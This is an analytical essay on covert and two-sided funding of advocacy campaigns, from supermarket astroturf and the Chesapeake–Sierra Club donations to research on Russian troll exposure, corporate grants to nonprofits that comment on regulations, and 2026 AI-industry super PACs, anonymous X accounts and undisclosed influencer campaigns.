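Fred Baggett, the head of Greenberg Traurig's national lobbying practice, told the committee's staff that using invented groups "for cover" was not uncommon. He claimed that Disney and Universal were the main funders of a campaign to save greyhounds in Florida, because they wanted to keep casinos out. This is one lobbyist's allegation, but journalists have documented in more detail two similar campaigns that companies ran against a competitor.

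In 2010, The Wall Street Journal reported that supermarket chains including Safeway, Supervalu and Ahold had secretly hired Saint Consulting, a Massachusetts firm, to block new Walmart stores. The newspaper had seen hundreds of pages of the firm's documents and interviewed former employees. They described managers who arrived in a town under assumed names and started a local protest or took over an existing one. The firm hired lawyers and traffic experts to delay the store, hoping the developer would give up. In Mundelein, Illinois, a developer thought he was fighting homeowners and didn't know that a grocery chain was behind their campaign.

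By 2019 Walmart was using a tactic that had earlier been used against it. The Wall Street Journal found that Walmart, the software company Oracle and the shopping mall owner Simon Property Group had backed the Free and Fair Markets Initiative, which claimed grassroots support and urged regulators to act against Amazon. At least one backer's support went through an intermediary. Most of the supposed members the newspaper contacted denied belonging, and one had been dead for years. The Disruptive Competition Project, an advocacy blog that sympathises with Amazon, summarises the newspaper's reporting in *Astroturf Exposé Reveals “Swampetition” at Work* (2019).

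Both campaigns are one-sided astroturf. The supermarkets and the residents they secretly helped all wanted to stop the Walmart store. The Free and Fair Markets Initiative said it wanted regulators to restrain Amazon, and its backers wanted the same. Many of the residents were probably sincere, so the Walmart case is close to astroturf in Lyon and Maxwell's narrow sense.

The first case would have been two-sided only if a supermarket chain had also paid for a residents' group in favour of the Walmart store. It had little reason to, since Walmart could afford its own campaign for the store.

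Walmart would have a more plausible motive to fund both sides in the Amazon case, because it is also a large online retailer and a law strict enough to hurt Amazon might hurt it too. It could in theory fund Amazon's critics to advance a bill and Amazon's defenders to remove the clauses that would apply to both companies. The Disruptive Competition Project doesn't report that Walmart did this, although it criticizes Amazon's rivals and would have had good reason to report it.

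### Chesapeake Energy and the Sierra Club

Companies also give money to groups that might otherwise campaign against them. Between 2007 and 2010, the Sierra Club, one of the best-known American environmental groups, accepted more than $25 million from the gas industry for its Beyond Coal campaign, which opposed coal-fired power stations. Most of the money came from Aubrey McClendon, the chief executive of Chesapeake Energy, and others connected with the company, then one of the largest American producers of natural gas. Michael Brune ended the arrangement in 2010, soon after becoming the club's executive director. Time magazine reported the donations in February 2012, and Brune confirmed them.

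On one reading, the company and the club shared an interest in closing coal plants. Coal and gas compete to fuel power stations, so Chesapeake gained customers whenever a coal plant closed. The club wanted coal plants to close because burning coal releases about twice as much carbon dioxide as burning gas for the same amount of electricity. Brune's predecessor, Carl Pope, openly favoured gas as a temporary replacement for coal. If the club would have fought coal anyway, the money only helped it do more.

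The other reading is that the gift gave Chesapeake influence over the club. Chesapeake extracted much of its gas by fracking (pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure), which some of the club's local activists were fighting. A gift to the coal campaign could have discouraged the national leadership from joining them. McClendon would not have needed to ask for this, because an organisation that relies on one donor for a major campaign has good reason to avoid upsetting him. Brune himself argued that the club shouldn't take money from companies it was trying to change.

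In 2012, after the money had stopped, the Sierra Club launched a campaign called Beyond Natural Gas. The timing fits the capture reading but doesn't prove it, because the club had a new leader by then and environmentalists had become more worried about methane leaks and polluted water. Both readings could also be true, since a donor can help a group with one campaign and make it more cautious about another. Internal discussions of fracking from 2007 to 2010 would be better evidence than the dates. The case for capture would be strong if they showed that staff had proposed a national campaign against fracking and managers had turned it down because of the donor.

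Chesapeake didn't fund both sides of one question under either reading. It and the Sierra Club were on the same side on coal, and although they were potential opponents on fracking, the donations didn't pay for any campaign against it. The arrangement was closer to a bear hug, but secret rather than public. An official who noticed in 2008 that the club was fairly relaxed about gas might have taken this as a sign that gas was fairly clean, without knowing that a gas company's chief executive was paying for the club's campaign against coal.

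## What covert two-sided campaigns achieve

Chesapeake's money might have misled an official about the Sierra Club in 2008, but nobody has shown that it did. The effect of the money is also unproven in most of the other cases so far. Investigators can often establish who paid, and sometimes what the payer wanted, but rarely what difference the money made.

Almost no studies of hidden sponsorship test what happens when one payer funds both sides. The closest are two studies of the Internet Research Agency, which ran accounts on both sides of several disputes. They found that the agency's posts reached many people but did not detectably change their opinions. There is stronger evidence that hidden funding reaches officials, but it comes from cases in which companies backed only their own side.

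### Attention

A covert campaign can reach millions of people and still be a tiny part of what most of them see. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked a survey of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts that appeared in their feeds in the eight months before the 2016 election. About 63% had at least one post from the agency in their feeds. If that share held for all American Twitter users, the agency reached about 32 million people.

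But 1% of the respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposures. Each was exposed to roughly 30,000 of the agency's posts. In the last month of the campaign, when the agency was busiest, the average feed contained about 4 of its posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent got none in any week of that month.

The audience was also lopsided. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the agency's posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. This fits the agency's preference for Trump, but makes the study a weaker test of two-sided campaigning.

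"Exposure" here only means that a post was available in a respondent's feed. Eady and colleagues couldn't tell whether the respondent read it. Most posts arrived through retweets by ordinary accounts the respondent followed.

In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) studied interactions with the agency's accounts among 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. About 19% had interacted with the accounts, under a broad definition that included having a friend who mentioned one. For those users, interactions with the agency's accounts made up an average of 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

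Neither study counts press coverage, which can matter more than the original audience, as it did with the red handprints in Paris.

### Opinion

Eady and colleagues surveyed the same people in April 2016 and again just before the election, asking for their views on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, and where each candidate stood. If the agency's posts were persuasive, people who had more of them in their feeds should have moved further towards Trump's positions.

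Eady and colleagues estimated small relationships, about 0.05 standard deviations for people's own positions and 0.06 for how far apart they thought the candidates were. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. The study could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 for 17 of the 18 outcomes.

Eady and colleagues also compared how people voted with how the model predicted they would have voted without the agency's posts. The posts were associated with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in Trump's vote, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78. The researchers compare this with Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, which they call his closest win. He won Michigan by only about 0.2 points, so the comparison is less reassuring than they suggest. But the estimate applies only to Twitter users, about a fifth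 of American adults, and Clinton needed to win several more states.

Bail and colleagues surveyed their Twitter users in October and November 2017. They looked for changes in six measures, including people's feelings about the other party, their ideology and the political accounts they followed. They found no significant effect on any of the six.

However, only 44 people in Bail and colleagues' main analysis had first interacted with the agency between the two surveys. In a simple comparison of those 44 with the other 1,106, researchers would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if it were about 0.4 standard deviations or larger. Eady and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which targeted issue ads had an effect of about 0.01. So the main result makes a dramatic effect unlikely, but it is little evidence against effects of the size that political advertising usually has.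 Bail and colleagues also found no effect in an analysis covering February 2016 to April 2018, which included 213 people who had interacted with the agency, but the only outcome they measured was a five-point ideology scale.

Average opinion is the wrong measure of a two-sided campaign's effect, because pushing 1,000 people to the left and 1,000 equally far to the right moves the two groups apart without changing the average. Both teams used measures that could detect this. Bail and colleagues measured how extreme people's ideology was, and Eady and colleagues asked people how far apart the candidates seemed. Neither team found more polarisation. This is the best available evidence that the agency's tweets didn't do much to divide the people who saw them.

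It has some large gaps, though. Exposure to the posts wasn't random. As *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* points out, the people who saw the agency's content were disproportionately already polarised, which confounds estimates of its effect. The same article cites a working paper in which users contacted by the agency's bots changed how often they tweeted and in what tone, but that result is also only a correlation.

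Both studies cover only Twitter, while the Houston rallies were organised on Facebook. Bail and colleagues couldn't study independents or the 2016 election, and they had no data on whether the agency changed which issues people cared about or how the press behaved. A survey of this size would also miss an operation that changes nobody's mind but gets a dozen people who already agree with it to attend a protest.

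The results aren't surprising, because most political persuasion achieves little. Bail and colleagues cite an analysis of 49 field experiments on American election campaigns that found an average effect of zero. To have an effect, foreign staff writing under false names would have had to do better than professional campaigners who knew the country.

### What regulators do with sponsored comments

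Officials are a more promising target, because there are fewer of them and they have to read what people send them. When an American agency proposes a rule, it normally has to invite public comments and consider them. It then publishes the final rule with a discussion of the arguments it received.

In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) used this paper trail to study companies that give to nonprofits. They collected almost a million comments that organisations submitted between 2003 and 2016, along with the tax forms of large companies' charitable foundations, which list every grant above $5,000. They then matched the grant recipients to nonprofits by name and location. Their data cover 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that commented at least once.

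For example, Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to make housing and credit affordable for poor and minority families. The next year, both commented on a rule meant to discourage risky mortgages, arguing that its requirements would stop people from buying homes. Bertrand and colleagues don't accuse either of deception. The institute had its own reason to worry about large down payments. But a regulator who saw a bank and a housing charity agree might have thought they had reached the same conclusion independently.

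A company and a charity in the same field often comment on the same rules whether or not the company funds the charity. Bertrand and colleagues therefore compared each pair with itself in other years. They counted a grant as recent if the company made it in the year of the comment or the year before.

| What they measured | Difference associated with a recent grant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
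| Whether the company and the nonprofit comment on the same rule | 76% more likely | The starting point is very low, at 0.175% of all possible pairs in a year |
| How similar their comments are | 0.06 standard deviations closer | The result could plausibly be chance |
| How similar the agency's discussion is to the company's comment | 0.16 standard deviations closer | The discussion isn't the rule itself |
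| How often the agency cites the company by name | 33% more often | Covers only agencies that regularly name commenters |

The last two rows compare companies that commented on the same rule, some of which had a recent grantee that also commented. Software calculates the similarity scores by comparing the words in the documents, giving more weight to unusual ones.

The timing of the grants suggests that they matter. In the strictest version of the test, a grant made in the year after a comment was not associated with joint commenting, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from a general closeness between the two organisations. The results for regulators also barely changed when Bertrand and colleagues accounted for how much each company spent lobbying the agency.

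These findings don't show that the grants changed any rule. A company may recruit its grantees for rules where it already has the strongest arguments or works hardest in other ways, in which case the regulator would have paid it more attention anyway. An agency can also discuss a company's comment at length to reject it. The safest reading is that a company gets more of the regulator's attention when a nonprofit it funds also comments.

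Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for the nonprofits' behaviour. Some may change their position for money. Others may already agree with the company, which pays them so that they can afford to comment. In Lyon and Maxwell's model of this second situation, a secret subsidy misleads an official even though it doesn't change the group's views.

Individual cases suggest that both happen. A church leader in Cleveland had expressed concerns about a plan by the electricity company FirstEnergy, and members of his congregation had marched against it. In 2016 the company's foundation gave the church $100,000, and that year he was the lead signer of a letter supporting the plan. In Florida, an NAACP branch that received money from Florida Power and Light filed comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying material. The state commission cited those comments when it cut its energy-efficiency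 goals by 90%.

The payment in the Cleveland case went to an opponent of the plan who then changed sides. Two-sided funding would require him to keep opposing it. To check whether companies and their recent grantees might be using similar words to make opposite arguments, Bertrand and colleagues counted the negative words in each comment. They found no consistent relationship between grants and whether the two comments matched in tone.

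These data show no sign that companies routinely fund nonprofits that argue against them, or that a grant brings a company and a nonprofit closer in tone. But the test is crude. A few companies could be paying their opponents without affecting an average over tens of thousands of pairs of comments.

Companies in the sample gave about $251 million a year to nonprofits that commented on the same rules they did, nearly half of what they spent lobbying the same agencies. Most of that may be ordinary charity. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), four of the same five economists estimate that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. Even that share is 2.5 times what companies give through their political action committees.

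Charity may work less well on legislators than on regulators. *The Political Implications of Corporate Philanthropy* (2023), an article in a student economics journal, compares energy companies' charitable giving with their campaign contributions. It finds some evidence that the contributions made members of Congress more hostile to environmental measures, but little evidence that the charity did. This may be because regulators have to deal with arguments from people who seem disinterested, while politicians also need money for the next election.

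### Trust, before and after exposure

A front group works partly because people like its name. *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007) tested this on students with messages from corporate front groups whose names hid the sponsors' interests. According to PR Watch's *Tracking the Front Group "Boomerang"*, the 204 students cared about at least one of three issues (protecting wetlands, controlling drug prices and reducing litter) but knew little about them.

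The messages weakened the students' support for the cause and improved their opinion of the front group. They didn't improve the students' opinion of the companies behind it, whose role was hidden. When the researchers revealed the deception, the front group lost what it had gained, and the students thought worse of the sponsors. Warning students in advance, by giving them a weak version of the argument with a rebuttal, also protected them against the messages.

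Charles Cho, of the ESSEC Business School in France, and his colleagues got a similar first result with websites. They built mock astroturf and grassroots sites about global warming and tested them on more than 200 undergraduates, according to DeSmog's *The Science of Astroturfing*. Those who used the astroturf sites became less certain about what causes global warming and about the human role in it, which may be enough for a company that profits from delay.

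These experiments measured students' reactions soon after they read something, with no rival campaign or journalists involved. The effects may fade, and people with stronger views may react less. The experiments are still better evidence of cause and effect than the Twitter studies, because the researchers controlled what the students saw.

It's less clear how completely exposure repairs the damage. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats*, a review of research on false information, describes Thorson's experiments on "belief echoes", in which a false claim continued to affect people's attitudes after they recognised it was false. Pfau and colleagues, however, found that the front group's gains disappeared after its sponsor was revealed. The results may differ because revealing a sponsor gives people a reason to distrust everything the group said, while a correction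 deals with only one claim. But a front group's arguments can be true, and learning who paid for them doesn't refute them.

Companies behave as if exposure would hurt them. Bertrand and colleagues quote a Monsanto executive on the importance of "keeping Monsanto in the background" in a campaign to defend its weedkiller. Exposure can also hurt recipients. GLAAD's president and six board members resigned after it emerged that the gay rights organisation had taken money from AT&T's foundation and endorsed the company's merger with T-Mobile.

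Covert campaigns may also harm honest groups. In an experiment with written scenarios, Lock and Seele found that people saw an astroturf organisation as barely trustworthy or authentic, and even less so if they thought the practice was common. People who think fakes are common could easily become suspicious of real residents' groups too, but the experiment doesn't establish this because its result is about the astroturf organisation itself. The activists in Washington who complained of looking like "Russian pawns" are an example of the harm, though one example doesn't show how often it happens.

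Eady and colleagues raise the same worry about elections. They suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which gave them a reason to doubt the election result. They didn't measure this. If they are right, exposing a hostile state's campaign can help create the distrust that the state wanted.

### From one side to both

Some of this evidence applies more to two-sided funding than the rest does. The Twitter studies suggest that a funder can't expect much polarisation from posts alone, whichever side they support. The experiments with front groups suggest that people would listen to either of two covertly funded groups if they didn't know about the funding.

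The findings on regulators apply poorly to two-sided campaigns. In *Hall of Mirrors*, a company benefits when a supposedly independent group seems to confirm what it says. If the company also paid a group to disagree, it would presumably lose some of that benefit. The disagreement might confuse the regulator, but we can't tell from these data, because Bertrand and colleagues measured whose words the agency picked up, not how long the rule took or whether the agency gave up on it. Delay is one of the most plausible reasons to fund both sides, and none of these studies measures it.

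A fairly inexpensive experiment could fill part of the gap. Researchers could show people messages from two invented groups on opposite sides of an unfamiliar issue, then tell some of them that one company had paid for both and tell a comparison group that it had paid for only one. This would test whether discovering a common funder makes people distrust one campaign, both or the whole debate.

Known cases can't fill the gap, because they are a biased sample. The FBI's cartoons became public after a burglary, and the Tigua affair after a Senate investigation. Most of the case studies in *Hall of Mirrors* come from court filings, leaks or journalists' work. Operations with many participants, careless emails or angry former clients are more likely to become known than small ones run by discreet people. *Hall of Mirrors* leaves out direct gifts from companies and large gifts from their executives,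 because the researchers couldn't trace them, so it would not have included Aubrey McClendon's donations to the Sierra Club.

The bias runs in both directions. Secrecy hides both operations that worked and ones that failed so completely that nobody noticed. Journalists prefer cases where something dramatic happened, and operators exaggerate their results to whoever is paying. A complete set of records is therefore more useful than a collection of scandals. The Mobil Foundation's leaked 1994 budget includes a paragraph on "Benefits to Mobil" for most grants. The grants whose stated benefits bear most directly on regulation make up about 10% of the total, so even in a document that looks damning, most of the money had other justifications.

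Two-sided funding is also hard to recognize when only one side leaks. Suppose again that each of two recipients has an independent one-in-ten chance of leaking. Out of 100 such schemes, 81 would stay secret, 18 would leak from one side only, and one would leak from both. Unless investigators followed the money back to the payer, they would record those 18 as ordinary astroturf. So the shortage of proven cases is weaker evidence that the tactic is rare than it first appears. Investigators are much more likely to see both sides when they get the payer's records, or those of a company that dealt with both campaigns, as Facebook did with the two pages in Houston.

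## AI companies, their political money and hidden sponsorship

Nobody has shown that an AI company or its backers secretly paid for genuine campaigns on both sides of an AI policy. The closest case so far involves two anonymous X accounts that journalists linked to an industry group in June 2026. One mocked people who fear AI, and the other posed as one of them. Hidden sponsors more often fund only one side, and both the industry and its critics have such sponsors.

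### Who pays, and who has to name their donors

Leading the Future, the biggest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025. According to Koltai, its filings show $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz, and that firm's founders. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network announced a total of more than $140 million in April 2026. That total included affiliated groups, and some of it may have been promises, since the newsletter article *The Influence Machine* describes it as contributions and commitments.

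Leading the Future must name its donors, but its sister nonprofit, Build American AI, doesn't have to. In 2025 the two ran a $10 million campaign for a federal law that would override state AI laws, according to *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer.

Their main rival, Public First Action, can also keep its donors private. The public knows about Anthropic's $40 million because Anthropic chose to announce it. Public First Action gave $24.3 million to three PACs: $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC and $1 million to Public First PAC. Public First PAC then sent $4 million to Jobs and Democracy and $300,000 to Defending Our Values, so some of the money behind a Jobs and Democracy ad may have passed through two other organisations first.

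In July 2026 Public First Action also announced a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to Sledge. About 40% of it, $21.3 million, went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. The AI money on the two sides of that race came from rival donors who wanted different results.

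Meta gave $20 million to its own committee for California, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, and $45 million to another for other states, the American Technology Excellence Project, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*. The first four initials of the California committee's name spell "Meta". The other committee's connection to Meta is clear from its filings but not from its name.

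Innovation Council Action is harder to assess. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* describes it as a dark-money group linked to David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser.

AI safety groups get much of their money from philanthropists. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), which mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is another important donor. American private foundations have to list their grants in public tax returns, but the charities that receive the grants generally don't have to name their donors, so this money is often easier to trace from the giver than from the recipient.

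| Organisation | Known money | Known sources | Must it name its donors publicly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million | The Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Yes |
| Build American AI | No public total | Leading the Future | No |
| Public First Action | At least $40 million | Anthropic | No |
| Public First Action's three super PACs | $24.3 million from Public First Action, plus other gifts | Public First Action; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million | Yes, but they can name the nonprofit as the donor |
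| Meta's two committees | $65 million | Meta | Yes |
| Innovation Council Action | No public total | Undisclosed | No |

Voters may also learn a donor's name too late for it to help them. The Intercept (2026) describes political groups that set up short-lived affiliates and time their spending around filing deadlines, which may hide the source of an ad for months.

The filings also don't always show what the money bought. In May 2026, Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that Leading the Future's two main affiliates, Think Big and American Mission, had each sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware corporations. Both corporations had registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). If the complaint is right, the public can see who gave the money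 but not which consultants received it. This matters because the consultants, not the donors, write the posts and hire the influencers.

### Company money and personal money

Greg Brockman's donations raise the question of whether OpenAI is a principal behind Leading the Future. He and his wife gave $25 million in their own names, which The Tech Oversight Project calculated was about a third of what the super PAC had raised at the time. OpenAI said in a post on 1 June 2026 that the couple had acted in a personal capacity and that the company neither directed the super PAC nor had visibility into its operations.

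On 3 May, Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, texted Transformer that four entities were funding his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with Zac Moffat and Josh Vlasto, who run Leading the Future. OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had advised on setting up the Leading the Future network. Transformer also reports that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane picked Vlasto to help lead it. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked.

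A spokesman for Leading the Future told Transformer that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffat and Vlasto made all the decisions. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. But Leamer said that Leading the Future funds his group, so some of the Brockmans' money could have reached it indirectly.

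Leamer was in a good position to know who his funders were, but he may have been loosely using the company's name for its president's money. A text message is also weaker evidence than a bank record. Official filings document the Brockmans' gift, while OpenAI's role as a funder remains an allegation with one witness.

The distinction may matter less to the people the money is meant to influence. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington quoted by Obsolete, wrote that congressional offices routinely say what "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. Teddy Schleifer, a New York Times reporter, explained that personal donations are attractive because a company can disown them or take credit for them, whichever is convenient. OpenAI's own staff were among those who wanted more distance from the super PAC. They pressed Lehane about it at a tense meeting in May, and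 some welcomed the June post because they could show it to congressional staff.

OpenAI's side has a real argument too. An executive is entitled to political opinions, and Brockman's co-donors have interests of their own. If every gift from a wealthy employee counted as the company's, large companies would appear to fund both sides of almost everything. It would be more reasonable to treat a personal gift as corporate when the company helped plan it, reimbursed it or had a say in how the recipient spent it. Lehane's early advice is relevant to whether the company helped with planning. Leamer's remark about funders having "a say" is relevant to whether it influenced spending, but Leading the Future contradicts that remark.

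Anthropic's case is different because the company gave most of the known money itself. Amodei also personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PACs. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave to the nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Yet the nonprofit has sent $24.3 million to super PACs. If the condition covered the full $40 million and the nonprofit kept to it, all $24.3 million came from other donors, whom the public can't identify.

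A condition that money not be spent on elections also restricts a nonprofit less than it appears to. Suppose a nonprofit has $10 million that it can't use on elections and $10 million that it can, and it wants to divide its budget equally between elections and other work. It pays its staff and policy researchers with the restricted money and spends the rest on elections, as it would have done without the condition. The condition would affect its plans only if it wanted to spend more than $10 million on elections.

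### Two accounts called "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer"

In June 2026, the journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to disagree about "doomers", a mocking name for people who think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. One account, "Doomers are dumb", made fun of doomers, while the other, "John Doomer", claimed to be one.

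Obsolete quotes a description of John Doomer's posts. Two weeks before an attack on the property of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, one post showed an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". Another compared Altman to a caterpillar that murders insects and wears their body parts. The account called AI's supporters "assimilated", predicted an apocalypse within 12 months and boasted of sending dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centres' ventilation.

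According to Transformer, Build American AI then admitted that one of its "outside vendor[s]" was behind multiple anonymous accounts that Lorenz and Johnston had exposed. The admission doesn't establish whether anyone at Build American AI asked for the accounts, knew about them or approved the posts.

Leading the Future had recently blamed a vendor in another case. After Johnston linked a Build American AI contractor to Acutus, a news site written by AI, the super PAC said that the vendor had used the site without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship. That statement does not show what the network knew about the X accounts. But two episodes so close together suggest, at best, that the network supervised its contractors badly.

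The case most easily meets the concealment condition, since nothing told readers who was behind the accounts. There was probably a single principal, or at least a single group of donors, because the vendor worked for Build American AI, which Leading the Future funds. But if the contractor acted on its own initiative, it might have been serving its own purposes, such as producing posts to show a client later as results.

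The case does not count as backing opposing sides because the John Doomer account, unlike the Houston pages, is not known to have brought together or otherwise helped sincere supporters. The account made AI's critics look dangerous and slightly ridiculous, which suited the same side as "Doomers are dumb".

One defence of the accounts is that they were satire. The name John Doomer is hardly subtle, and the dryer lint is presumably a joke. Satirists often write in the voice of the people they mock, and few add a label. But the rifle post is difficult to tell from a real threat, especially for someone who sees it alone in a feed. The defence also doesn't explain why a political group's contractor was publishing anonymously. That kept readers from judging the motives behind the posts, as they could with a cartoonist who mocks AI's critics under his own name.

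If the accounts were satire, the case is even further from two-sided funding, because both would have been mocking the same people. If readers were supposed to take John Doomer for a real activist, it was a false-flag account, which is also one-sided.

The "false flag" label and the phrase "calls for violence" come from The Tech Oversight Project. The rifle post could justify "calls for violence", but most of the other posts Obsolete quotes are insults and predictions. The Tech Oversight Project also reports that the network's content was amplified almost exclusively by people affiliated with Leading the Future, and it names Vlasto and the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon. But the only content it describes in detail mocked AI's critics and the lawmakers who listened to them. Sharing such posts is unpleasant but doesn't deceive anyone about which side they came from.

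It would be much more serious if someone who knew John Doomer's posts were fake had cited them as proof that AI's critics were violent. Lorenz and Johnston wrote that figures associated with the super PAC had blamed this kind of language for the attacks on Altman. A payer who wanted to make its opponents look extreme would do that. But there was also real hostility to Altman to complain about, and blaming a style of rhetoric isn't the same as citing a fake example of it. The vendor's contract and any messages approving the posts would be better evidence of the motive than the posts themselves.

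### One investor, two positions on the same bill

Andreessen Horowitz has come closer to literally funding both sides, though probably by accident. In 2026, after some of its employees objected, OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. It endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315, instead. Build American AI, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, endorsed SB 315 shortly after OpenAI did, but the American Innovators Network, which the firm also backs, opposed it.

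The same thing happened with New York's RAISE Act. The American Innovators Network opposed it, while Leading the Future endorsed it after spending millions of dollars against its sponsor, Bores. One firm was therefore helping to fund groups that took opposite positions on two bills.

Andreessen Horowitz's funding is hard to call covert. Its gifts to Leading the Future appear in public filings, and Transformer could routinely report its support for the American Innovators Network. The firm also may not have wanted the endorsements. It has long argued against a "patchwork" of state laws, and Transformer attributes the endorsements to Leading the Future's attempt to please two sets of backers whose views had diverged. Andreessen Horowitz declined to comment.

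Build American AI also risked little by supporting SB 315, because the bill had already passed. An endorsement at that stage can still influence what happens next. OpenAI suggested that SB 315, the RAISE Act and a Californian law could set the standard for federal legislation, a strategy that Lehane calls "reverse federalism". A company that expects a federal law has a reason to praise the state laws it would find easiest to accept, even if its allies fought them at the time.

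The episode shows the difficulty of assuming that a group has a single principal. A group's positions are reasonable evidence of what its donor wants if it has only one, but with several, a donor can end up paying for a position it opposes because another donor had more influence at the time. An investigator who knew only that Andreessen Horowitz was behind both positions on SB 315 could easily have mistaken a disagreement among donors for a plot.

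### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

OpenAI used its own money to fund a campaign in California whose sponsor was less obvious to the people it recruited. In late 2025, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families about media and technology, had rival proposals for a ballot measure on children's use of AI chatbots. They merged their proposals in January 2026.

The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition then asked child-safety groups for support. Its outreach emails didn't mention OpenAI's funding, and some groups withdrew after finding out. OpenAI had met its duty to disclose through a state filing that named the company. Campaign finance specialists check such filings, but a small charity deciding whether to support the coalition was unlikely to look there first.

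The merger left only one proposal, so OpenAI was not funding both sides. The coalition better illustrates how a company can steer a compromise by joining the campaign for reform. In California, if voters approve two conflicting measures in the same election, the one with more votes prevails. A company that expects a strict measure to pass can therefore weaken its opponents' position by proposing a milder one.

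Suppose that under a strict measure a company would lose 10 and a nonprofit would gain 10, while under a compromise the company would lose 4 and the nonprofit would gain 7. If neither passes, both get 0. The table assumes that the compromise is certain to pass if the two sides agree on it.

| | Chance that the strict measure wins | Company's expected cost without a deal | Nonprofit's expected benefit without a deal | Does the nonprofit prefer the compromise, worth 7? |
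|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival measure | 80% | 8 | 8 | No |
| The company proposes a rival measure | 60% | 6 | 6 | Yes |

The company would like to settle in either case, since the compromise costs it only 4. The nonprofit agrees only after the rival measure has reduced its chances. The company doesn't have to persuade the nonprofit that the strict version was a bad idea, and the nonprofit is right to accept the deal, given its new position. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the possibility that voters would have liked the milder measure on its merits.

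This kind of bargain can be made openly, as when OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced their agreement. Secrecy helps at the next stage, when the coalition recruits other groups. A child-safety charity that knows an AI company is paying will want to read the clauses on that company's obligations carefully and may ask for changes before giving its support, so it is more likely to sign if it thinks it is joining other charities. Legislators and voters then see a long list of children's organisations and assume that each has examined the proposal.

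There is a decent case for letting companies into such coalitions. A well-funded opposition campaign might have defeated the strict measure and left children with no new protection. OpenAI also knows more than most charities about what its chatbots can reliably do. Neither point justifies leaving the funder's name out of an email. A reader could judge how far OpenAI steered the result by comparing Common Sense Media's original proposal with the merged version to see which obligations disappeared, and then asking whether the groups that signed knew about those changes.

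### Influencers who don't mention the client

Build American AI's influencer campaign came to light because its agency, SM4, offered money to Lorenz, who reports on this kind of arrangement. She wrote about it for WIRED in May 2026. An SM4 staff member said the aim was to shift public debate subtly by presenting China's progress in AI as a danger to Americans. According to Transformer, the agency also said it reported directly to Vlasto, which makes it harder for Leading the Future to attribute the campaign to a distant contractor.

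*The Influence Machine* objects that the viewer of such a video would see a lifestyle creator giving a personal opinion. The opinion may be sincere. A creator who already worries about China loses nothing by accepting $5,000 to say so, much like the interest group in Lyon and Maxwell's model that lobbies only when someone covers its costs. But the audience can no longer tell whether many creators independently started worrying about China in the same month.

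A larger set of campaigns, which Model Republic described in November 2026, appears to have run through a marketing company called Urban Legend. For more than a year, over 80 influencers on X promoted articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Their links passed through a tracking address that Model Republic connected to Urban Legend, partly because some of the destination addresses included the company's name as the traffic source. Under an old version of its terms, the company paid creators for "conversions", such as clicks or sign-ups. Urban Legend declined to comment.

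Model Republic found at least two dozen AI-related campaigns. Most of the posts showed no sign of sponsorship, but one disclosed that it was an ad and mentioned Build American AI. Several others promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, a senior policy adviser at Innovation Council Action, and some promoted sales of Nvidia's chips to China. The campaigns' link to Urban Legend is strong, but these connections are weaker evidence of who paid. A client might order a campaign that promotes someone else's article, and a company may benefit from a campaign it didn't pay for.

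Some of the articles may have been advertisements as well. Four of the five from the site Trending Politics were filed there as sponsored. The first tracking link for an unsigned Upward News article praising chip sales to China appeared within two and a half hours of publication. A reader who clicked an undisclosed ad could therefore have landed on another ad that looked like independent journalism.

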